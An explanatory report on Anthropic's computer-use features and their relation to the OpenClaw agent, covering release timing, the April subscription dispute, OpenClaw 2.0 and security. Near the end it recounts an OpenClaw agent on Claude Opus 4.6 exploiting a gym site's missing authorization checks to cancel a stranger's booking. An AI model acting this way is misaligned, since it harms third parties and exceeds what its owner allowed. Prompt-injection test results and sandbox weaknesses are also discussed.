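He said that when he started work on Cowork, he had imagined giving Claude its own cursor so that a person and Claude could use the same desktop at once. The idea failed because macOS and Windows are designed for one user at a time. If Claude clicks on a spreadsheet while the person is typing an email, the spreadsheet comes to the front and the person's next words may go into a cell. Claude could work in the background inside Chrome because Chrome is a single program, but doing the same across the whole operating system was much harder.

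Rieseberg was still weighing several other arrangements. Claude could use a separate computer that the user sets up and occasionally checks, use one in the cloud, or take over the user's own computer when they step away. The March release, combined with Dispatch, came closest to the last option, since Anthropic advertised it for use while the user is out.

He was also unsure how much Claude should see. People are comfortable sharing some things on their computers and very uncomfortable sharing others, and he thought "intimacy" described the problem better than privacy. Even if Claude could judge what was too personal to look at, he doubted that people would want it to. Anthropic eventually had the user decide app by app.

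Rieseberg said the only way to make Claude's control of a person's computer really safe was probably to have that person approve every action, down to each word Claude typed. Nobody would use such a product, because people need to hand over a task and walk away. He preferred the Swiss cheese model, in which several imperfect protections overlap so that one catches what another misses. The March feature followed this approach with app permissions, blocked apps, training and a scan for prompt injection.

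Despite these doubts, Rieseberg said he did not think Claude was far from being "very effective" at using a person's real computer. Just before saying this, he noticed that one host's copy of Claude had an add-on for automating the Mac and asked whether the host used it. When the host asked why, Rieseberg said there was no particular reason. He also said that throughout his career he had avoided hinting at unreleased work. His team was probably well into the feature by then, so he may have left questions open partly out of discretion.

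OpenClaw came up once in the interview, when the host Alessio Fanelli said people liked running it on a Mac mini because the agent then had "its own home". Rieseberg replied with the story of the second cursor and did not mention OpenClaw. He did not mention it in the April interview either, but the host, Matt Turck, never asked about it. His silence is weak evidence either way, because an Anthropic engineer had little reason to bring up a competitor whose author had just joined OpenAI.

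### Why Anthropic built it

OpenClaw very probably did not cause Anthropic to build screen control. Anthropic had been selling the ability to developers for thirteen months when Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw, and it had already predicted that the ability would become easier for people with less technical experience to use.

Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code, described an even longer plan in an interview published as Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*. He said that Anthropic had long bet on coding as the path to safe and very capable AI, and that the way to get there was to teach the model to code, then to use tools, then to use computers. Cherny spoke before the March release, so he was not defending it against a charge of imitation. He gave no date for the plan and may have remembered it as tidier than it was, but the 2024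 beta is independent evidence that Anthropic was following it.

Rieseberg's idea for a second cursor is more specific evidence about the desktop. If he had it when he started on Cowork, he had it by early January, since Cowork came out on January 12. Few people outside a circle of programmers had heard of OpenClaw by then. He could be misremembering the date, but he is unlikely to have invented the story, because it is about a plan that failed.

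Better models are the best explanation for when Anthropic followed its developer beta with a product for subscribers. The 2024 model failed most of its test tasks, and Rieseberg recalled that computer use had been "barely usable" about a year before the interview. Few people would pay for an assistant that usually fails. By February 2026, Anthropic had a model that completed nearly three quarters of a similar set of short tasks and could offer it to subscribers on its cheapest paid plan.

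VentureBeat's argument suggests demand as another possible cause. Anthropic could have had the technology and the plan but still needed OpenClaw to show that ordinary people would let an agent use their computers. But it already had evidence of demand for agents from its own customers. In the April interview, Rieseberg said he became convinced over the December holidays, when he saw people "crawling over glass" to use Claude Code for work it was not designed for. Some newsletters were teaching non-programmers how to find the terminal.

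OpenClaw also did little to show the value of screen control. Its users praised it for answering messages, remembering things and starting work by itself, and it did most of that work with commands. A company that looked to OpenClaw for ideas would have had much better reasons to build Channels than to teach Claude to click through a spreadsheet.

### Why it came out in March

OpenClaw more plausibly affected the date. Rieseberg said in April that Cowork's roadmap covered one month "at most". If the team planned the Mac feature the same way, it decided on a March release no earlier than late February. By then OpenClaw was well known. In mid-February, shares in Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers, rose by as much as 42% in one day. The Telegraph attributed the rise to talk of running OpenClaw on them, while Reuters also cited a share purchase by the company's chief executive.

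The team plans a month ahead, so it could have responded quickly to OpenClaw, but it had also worked quickly when OpenClaw was still obscure. Rieseberg recalled that Cherny had told him to ship something for non-programmers by Friday, and that he had bargained for an extension until Monday. The result was Cowork. A short schedule in March is therefore normal for this team and does not need OpenClaw to explain it.

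The strongest rival explanation is the arrival of the Vercept team, whose engineers had joined Anthropic less than four weeks before the Mac release. If Anthropic was waiting for them to help finish the feature, that would largely explain the date. In April, Turck said to Rieseberg that Anthropic had bought Vercept and quickly released its capabilities. Rieseberg did not dispute this, but he was answering a question about why Claude works on the user's own machine instead of in the cloud.

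But OpenClaw may have influenced the purchase. It became famous in late January, about four weeks before the purchase was announced. That would be fast for buying a company, though possible for a small start-up. If talks had already begun, a craze for desktop agents would have been a good reason to hurry them.

Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid looking late after other companies' launches. Perplexity had announced an agent for the Mac mini on 11 March, and Manus had released one for Mac and Windows five days later. This explanation still partly involves OpenClaw, because Perplexity had chosen the same machine that OpenClaw's users were buying. OpenClaw could have put pressure on Anthropic through its imitators even if nobody at Anthropic was worried about OpenClaw itself.

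Nobody at Anthropic has said on record that the team moved the release date. The new model and the new engineers are enough to explain the timing, and OpenClaw is unlikely to have done more than bring forward a nearly finished product by some weeks.

### What Anthropic may have borrowed

The Mac feature bears little resemblance to OpenClaw. They differ in how they find a button on the screen and in whether they ask before acting. OpenClaw's security failures could have made Anthropic more cautious, but Anthropic's Chrome extension was already asking for permission before OpenClaw existed.

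Both products work on the owner's computer, a similarity that is more interesting because Perplexity and Manus had started in the cloud. Rieseberg gave practical reasons for Anthropic's choice. If Claude logged in to someone's bank from a data center, the bank might lock the account and ask the customer to visit a branch with a passport. He also doubted that most people would press a "magic button" that copied their whole computer to Anthropic's servers. These reasons would apply even if OpenClaw didn't exist, and Cowork had worked with local files since its release.

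It is less clear that Dispatch was an answer to OpenClaw. OpenClaw had shown for months how useful it was to send a task from a phone to a computer at home. But the idea was already circulating. Another Latent Space host, swyx, asked Rieseberg whether Remote Control worked with Cowork yet and called it "an obvious thing" to add. In April, Rieseberg said that starting a task at a set time was no great innovation, but that Cowork's scheduled tasks taught users they did not need to watch Claude work. Dispatch could serve the same purpose, and it fits what he had said before the launch about moving people from questions to longer and longer tasks.

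Steinberger later accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's features, and the accusation is most convincing for Channels. OpenClaw worked with Telegram 101 days before Claude Code did, and chat apps were central to OpenClaw's appeal. Anthropic had its own phone app and had released Dispatch for it two days before Channels, so people could already reach Claude from a phone. Anthropic needed Telegram only for people who preferred to message an agent in a chat app they already used, a habit OpenClaw had made popular. The Information's article, published the same week as the Mac release, also listed iMessage among the apps that worked with Claude, and OpenClaw had supported iMessage since early January.

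OpenClaw seems likely to have had some influence on Channels, although Channels too can be explained without it. Channels can also carry messages from other software, and a chat app is an easy first use for such a system. Chat bots were also common long before OpenClaw. These facts help explain why Channels was easy for Anthropic to build, but they don't explain as well why it chose Telegram and Discord in March 2026.

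Anthropic did not adopt the heartbeat, one of OpenClaw's most distinctive features, which a company trying to reproduce the whole product would have wanted. It may have left the heartbeat out because of cost. OpenClaw users who pay by the token pay for the extra runs themselves, but under a flat subscription Anthropic would have paid for much of them.

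## April to December 2026: the subscription dispute and later versions

The Decoder reported that Anthropic extended computer use to Windows on Friday 3 April, eleven days after the Mac release. Late the same day, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that Claude subscriptions would stop covering OpenClaw and similar tools. The change took effect on 4 April and removed the cheapest way to run OpenClaw on Claude.

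### What changed for OpenClaw's users

Until then, an OpenClaw owner could connect the program to Claude with an API key and pay by the token, or sign in with a Claude account. With an account, OpenClaw's usage counted toward the owner's Pro or Max plan limits at no extra charge. According to Heise's *Anthropic is removing OpenClaw from its Claude subscriptions*, Anthropic had never intended this use of its subscriptions, but OpenClaw's setup had made it possible.

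From 4 April, owners who wanted to stay with Claude had to use an API key or turn on "extra usage", a pay-as-you-go charge on top of the subscription. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* quoted Anthropic's email to customers, which offered a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Claude Code Users Will Need to Pay More for OpenClaw* reported that the rule covered every outside harness, starting with OpenClaw.

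The change could more than triple an owner's monthly bill. In the March comparison, an agent that did five average tasks a day on Opus 4.6 and checked for work once an hour used about $233 worth of tokens a month. An owner whose $100 Max plan had covered this usage would now pay about $233 a month for the agent, plus $100 to keep the plan for Claude Code or Cowork. The one-time credit would cover about 13 days of the agent's usage.

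### Anthropic's reason

Cherny said Anthropic had not designed its subscriptions for the "usage patterns of these third-party tools" and, with limited capacity, was giving priority to customers of its own products and API. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* quoted Aakash Gupta, an AI product manager, calling the old arrangement a "$20/month all-you-can-eat buffet". The plans did have usage limits, but a flat price only works for the seller if most customers stay well below them.

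Suppose ten people each pay $100 for a plan that allows up to $400 worth of use. If nine of them use $40 worth each and one uses $400 worth, the company provides $760 worth of use for $1,000. If five of them connect an agent that runs day and night and reaches the limit, while the other five still use $40 worth each, the company provides $2,200 worth for the same $1,000. Nobody has exceeded a limit, but the company has to raise the price, lower the limits for everyone or keep the agents out.

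Some evidence suggests that OpenClaw was this kind of customer. Heise's video team spent $109.55 testing it for a day in January with Claude Opus and an API key. Anthropic put the average cost of a professional programmer using Claude Code at $6 a day. Heise's figure is about 18 times as high, but it comes from a day of deliberately heavy testing, while Anthropic's average includes quiet days.

The Next Web (2026) made a much stronger claim, that one OpenClaw agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of tokens in a full day. Fu and colleagues measured an average cost of $1.35 per Mac task on Opus 4.6. At that rate, even $1,000 would pay for about 740 tasks, or one every two minutes around the clock. Some installations may have run that many, but the figure is a poor guide to typical use. The Hugging Face researcher, who thought the program expensive, had spent a little under $60 a day.

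Anthropic was also short of computing capacity. Axios reported that the company had already tightened its limits on five-hour sessions at busy times. The shortage makes Cherny's explanation believable, though he gave no figure for how much of the load came from OpenClaw.

### Steinberger's accusation

Steinberger and a colleague, Dave Morin, tried and failed to talk Anthropic out of the change. Steinberger then accused the company of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its closed product and afterward shutting out open source. He also shared workarounds with users.

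The dates lend the accusation some support. Anthropic had released Channels, its closest equivalent to OpenClaw's chat-app messaging, 16 days before the change, and the Mac feature 12 days before. A subscriber who lost OpenClaw on 4 April could get many of the same functions from Claude at no extra cost.

But Anthropic had started restricting outside harnesses before it released most of those features. 凤凰网's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, traces the policy to the start of the year, when Anthropic changed a setting on its servers that stopped several outside tools, including OpenClaw and the coding agents OpenCode and Cline, from working with subscriptions. In mid-February it revised its terms to say that customers could use a Claude login only in Claude Code and on Claude.ai. Cowork's scheduled tasks, Remote Control, Dispatch and Channels all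 came later. The Hugging Face researcher was already paying by the token that winter for fear of a ban. Enforcement became much stricter in April.

"Shutting out" is also too strong, because OpenClaw still worked with every Claude model for anyone who paid the API price. The owners lost a discount. But Anthropic kept that discount for its own harnesses, which gave Claude Code and Cowork an advantage that no improvement to OpenClaw could match. Cherny openly admitted this preference when he said the company was prioritizing its own products.

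Anthropic's explanation and Steinberger's complaint can therefore both be right. Anthropic was short of capacity and had to refuse some work, so it refused work that came through a competitor's program. It could instead have limited heavy use in every harness, which would have been better for light OpenClaw users and worse for heavy Claude Code users.

Anthropic also temporarily blocked Steinberger from Claude. When people asked why an OpenAI employee was using it, he said he used it only to test OpenClaw updates, so that they would not break the program for people who ran it with Claude. The blogger Manton Reece guessed that Anthropic was generally less open than its rivals, or that it lacked computing power and favored profitable users. Neither explanation requires a personal grudge. An automatic check that mistook his testing for abuse would explain the block equally well, so the episode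 adds little to the case against Anthropic.

### From a ban to a monthly credit

Anthropic changed its policy several more times.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's policy on outside harnesses |
|---|---|
| Start of the year | A server change stops several of them from using subscriptions |
| Mid-February | New terms limit Claude logins to Claude Code and Claude.ai |
| 4 April | Subscription limits no longer cover OpenClaw, with others to follow |
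| Mid-June | Anthropic announces a separate monthly credit for agents and suspends the plan two hours later |
| July | Use through a Claude login is still charged by the token |
| October | Max and Team plans include monthly API credits |

The June plan would have covered the Agent SDK, a kit for building Claude into other programs, and outside apps that signed in through it. It would also have covered a Claude Code command that runs one instruction and exits, which people use in scripts. All this use would have drawn on a separate credit instead of counting toward the subscription. 凤凰网 described the credit as free tokens for agents, but the change would have been a cut for anyone whose scripts had been using more of the subscription than the credit was worth. After two hours Anthropic said it was withdrawing the credit and working out another way for subscribers to use agents.

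In July, a programmer who signed in to Claude from Pi, another outside harness, still saw a warning that such use "is billed per token, not your Claude plan limits", as reproduced in Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026). The blogger's larger complaint was that a subscription tied people to Claude Code, which the blogger thought was worse than OpenCode.

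By 7 October, subscribers could get part of the old discount back. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists a monthly credit of $100 for the $100 Max plan and $200 for the $200 plan. Team plan members get $20 or $100 each, pooled and capped at $500 per team. The credit works with any Claude model available through the API. Anthropic describes it as a way to build Claude into "your own apps and agents" and does not mention OpenClaw. But OpenClaw accepts an API key, so subscribers who use it should be able to spend the credit on it.

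The owner first has to link the plan to an account on Anthropic's developer site. Unused credit expires each month, and if the credit runs out and the account has no other money, the agent stops until the next month.

At the March prices, the $100 credit would almost cover an Opus 4.6 agent that did one average task a day and ran the standard half-hourly heartbeat, which cost about $102 a month. The $200 credit would cover three tasks a day. A light user could be better off than before April, because the agent and the owner's own work no longer draw on the same limits. An agent doing five tasks a day would cost $64 a month more than the $200 credit. Pro subscribers, who pay $20, get no credit.

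OpenAI took the opposite approach in the spring and offered to let its subscriptions cover OpenClaw. It had good reason to, since it employed Steinberger and any owner who gave up Claude was a possible customer. A former employee of several AI labs told Axios that Anthropic stressed efficiency, while people at OpenAI assumed that Altman could always raise more money for computing. The two companies may have faced similar costs and differed in how much they would spend to win users, so OpenAI's offer doesn't show that Anthropic had capacity to spare.

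Google was stricter than either, at least for a time. In *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer complained that the company had locked paying users of Antigravity, its coding tool, out of their accounts without warning. The customer asked Google to slow down heavy users instead of banning them. Anthropic's April policy let customers keep their accounts and gave them a way to pay.

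### Claude works in the background

In March, Claude and its user could not comfortably work on the same Mac at the same time, because Claude needed the pointer and keyboard. Anthropic removed much of this conflict at the start of September.

*Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Claude now does most of its screen work in the background, so a person can write an email while Claude copies figures from an invoice into an accounting program. If Claude can finish a task only by taking over the full screen, it asks for permission, once per session. If it needs the keyboard while the person is typing, it waits for them to stop. This avoids the misdirected typing that was a problem with Rieseberg's early idea of a second cursor.

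Claude still uses the screen only as a last resort. Before that, it tries a browser, which can now be either Chrome or one built into the Claude app.

Working in the background makes the feature more useful for small jobs during the day, when the March version would have interrupted the user. Someone at the computer can answer a permission request or stop a task much sooner than someone who is away. But they are looking at their own work, so they may not notice a wrong click in a background window any sooner than if they were away.

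The background feature launched as a beta for Pro and Max subscribers, only in the Mac app. Windows users had the ordinary version of computer use in both Cowork and Claude Code.

The Decoder had doubted in March that control of a whole desktop would become reliable and secure enough for real work, since OpenAI's browser agent had not been reliable enough to catch on. The most encouraging later security result is that no prompt injection succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The test covered only the browser, and its result does not by itself show an improvement over Sonnet 4.6. Attacks had succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in 0.51% of scenarios, and a model that vulnerable would have no failures in 129 equally hard scenarios about half the time (0.9949¹²⁹ ≈ 0.52). The newer test may well have been harder, in which case zero is a real improvement.

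### OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw's developers released version 2.0 on 30 August. They had planned to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app, but found that this required reworking most of the program. By their count, the release had 933 contributors, 569 of them new, and included more than 16,000 sets of changes, about half of all those the project had ever accepted. The project had previously published 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days, and then none for almost seven weeks before version 2.0.

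The break was probably overdue. TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026) mentions complaints through July that the gateway would not start after an update. This is a serious fault in an agent meant to watch an inbox while its owner is away, because the owner may not find out until a message has gone unanswered.

The version 2.0 installer looks for access a new owner already has, such as a ChatGPT or Claude login, an API key or a model on the computer. The owner no longer has to choose a model and enter a key before anything works. The installer sends the chosen model a test request and saves the setting only if it gets an answer. The owner can then finish the setup by talking to the agent.

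A Claude login that passes the installer's test doesn't guarantee that the subscription will cover later use of OpenClaw. In July, Anthropic was still charging such use as extra usage, and the October credits don't apply to extra usage in Anthropic's own apps. To use the credit for OpenClaw, an owner can enter an API key from the linked developer account.

The largest new feature is shared sessions. One person can start a job, such as comparing suppliers, and bring in a colleague who sees the conversation and the files so far. An administrator decides whether the colleague can read only, make suggestions, draft messages or take part fully. OpenClaw's team used the feature to build the release. Franzen saw it as a move from a personal agent toward something an organization could deploy for its staff, with roles, approvals and records of the agent's actions.

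By then OpenClaw no longer relied on Peekaboo alone to control the screen. It had added Codex and TryCua as options in the spring, so owners could choose among three suppliers, including OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.

The project released more versions in the autumn. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) added full backups and a way to find the skills already installed on a computer. Backups had become more important with version 2.0, which moved conversations into a database and made it hard to go back to an older version. The October documentation includes guides for moving to OpenClaw from Claude and Hermes, a competing open-source agent.

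### The sandbox is still optional

Version 2.0 fixed some of the weaknesses researchers found in the winter. When the agent needs a password, OpenClaw now keeps it out of the chat and the text sent to the model. Owners can keep passwords in 1Password, and the program shows where a plugin came from.

The release did not turn on the sandbox by default, so an agent on a new installation could still run commands directly on the owner's computer, as in January. The Register, a technology news site, called the release "glitter" on a "slow-burning security dumpster fire". It also objected that OpenClaw stored passwords on disk unencrypted, and that the controls on shared sessions did not restrict access to files or the network. Those controls limit who may give the agent instructions, so a colleague with full access could still direct it to any file it could open.

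OpenClaw's launch post lists security among the things that changed but does not discuss the sandbox. The project's defense is the one its developers gave in May, that running commands freely is a deliberate choice for an agent with one trusted owner. A strict sandbox would have broken some of the uses people liked most. But this defense was more persuasive for the OpenClaw of early 2026 than for version 2.0, which the project designed for beginners and groups. A beginner is less likely to know that the sandbox exists, and a shared agent no longer has one owner. VentureBeat suggested that organizations wanting tighter isolation might prefer NanoClaw, a smaller alternative that runs its agents in containers, separated from the rest of the machine.

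Isolation would not have prevented the best-known incident of the summer. An Australian man asked his OpenClaw agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, to book him into a morning gym class. The agent found that the gym's booking software let it reserve places months further ahead than the rules allowed. In a message that Willison quoted, it wrote that the software also had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". It tried this on the person at the top of the waiting list, and the cancellation went through, moving its owner from fourth place to third.

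The agent did the damage on the gym's system, through a website it had good reason to visit, so a sandbox around the owner's computer would have made no difference. A rule requiring the agent to ask before changing anything online might have stopped it. The model was Anthropic's, and Anthropic's testers had seen Claude models take improper shortcuts to finish a task. A Cowork user could have had the same problem if Claude had reached the gym's site through the browser. Cowork's per-site permissions would not have helped much, because the user wanted Claude on that site.

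### Microsoft and Meta

Meanwhile, larger companies built on OpenClaw or imitated it. Nadella had compared it to a virus in February, but by May Microsoft was internally testing ClawPilot, a desktop environment based on OpenClaw, through a project called Lobster. The two positions are compatible, since a company that considers a program dangerous but useful has good reason to build a version it can control. However, an internal test is weaker evidence of OpenClaw's influence than a product on sale.

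Meta went further and acknowledged OpenClaw's influence on its new assistant, Muse. In September, users noticed that Muse had system files with the same names and contents as OpenClaw's, including SOUL.md, which describes an agent's character. Nat Friedman, who leads product work at Meta's superintelligence lab, said the company had written Muse from scratch but that OpenClaw had "heavily inspired" it. According to *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (2026), ClawBeat's summary of a TechCrunch report, Friedman thought Steinberger had got those files "exactly right".

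The evidence for Steinberger's accusation against Anthropic is much weaker than the evidence of copying in Muse. In Muse's case, an oddly named file with matching text is hard to explain by coincidence, and Friedman confirmed what it suggested. The accusation against Anthropic could still be true of Channels, but it rests on broad features, such as messages through Telegram, and on their dates.

TechSpot argued that OpenClaw had lost attention because it worked so well that competitors such as ChatGPT Work, Claude Cowork and Microsoft's Scout "absorbed the blueprint". This is only partly right for Cowork, which Anthropic released before OpenClaw became famous. The argument fits Cowork's later additions better, such as schedules and tasks sent from a phone.

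### Downloads and users

Searches for OpenClaw fell substantially after March. By the end of August, the most popular comment about version 2.0 on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, was a question about who was still using it. TechSpot found that the remaining users relied on it for a few dull, regular jobs, such as watching an inbox, scanning a home network or comparing flights. Some newcomers were choosing Hermes or a lighter copy of OpenClaw.

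Downloads, however, seem to have grown. On 24 March, people and machines downloaded OpenClaw more than 400,000 times from npm, a public store of program code. The one-day record, set earlier that month, was 500,000. In late August, ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) reported 4.7 million downloads in a single week, or about 671,000 a day on average, a third more than the March record. If both counts come from npm, that week must have come after 24 March, because seven days at the earlier record would total only 3.5 million.

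ClawBeat's headline reported 4.7 million downloads as 4.7 million people, which is certainly wrong. npm counts a download every time a computer fetches the package, whether a person or an automated process requested it. An owner who installed every update in the spring would have downloaded OpenClaw about three times a week. If a company had 1,000 temporary rented servers reinstall the program every hour, they would produce 168,000 downloads a week without adding a single user. The Cline attack in the winter had also installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers whose owners had not asked for it.

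The count also leaves out people who use spin-offs such as NemoClaw, as The Information pointed out. It doesn't distinguish an agent that answers messages every day from one that its owner tried once and forgot. Downloads can therefore rise while public interest falls. A smaller group may have been running more installations, or automated systems may have been fetching the package more often.

Counts of running installations would be better, but they are scarce. 凤凰网 wrote that an estimated 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running when Anthropic changed its policy in April. This is probably SecurityScorecard's count of installations that anyone could reach from the internet. If so, it leaves out every installation that was properly closed to outside access and is closer to a minimum than a total.

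There appears to be no public count of how many people use Claude's screen control. Downloads of the desktop app would not measure this, because subscribers install the app for other reasons. The growth Anthropic reported in February was for Claude Code as a whole, before the Mac feature existed. It shows that Anthropic had many customers to offer the feature to, but not how many of them turned it on.
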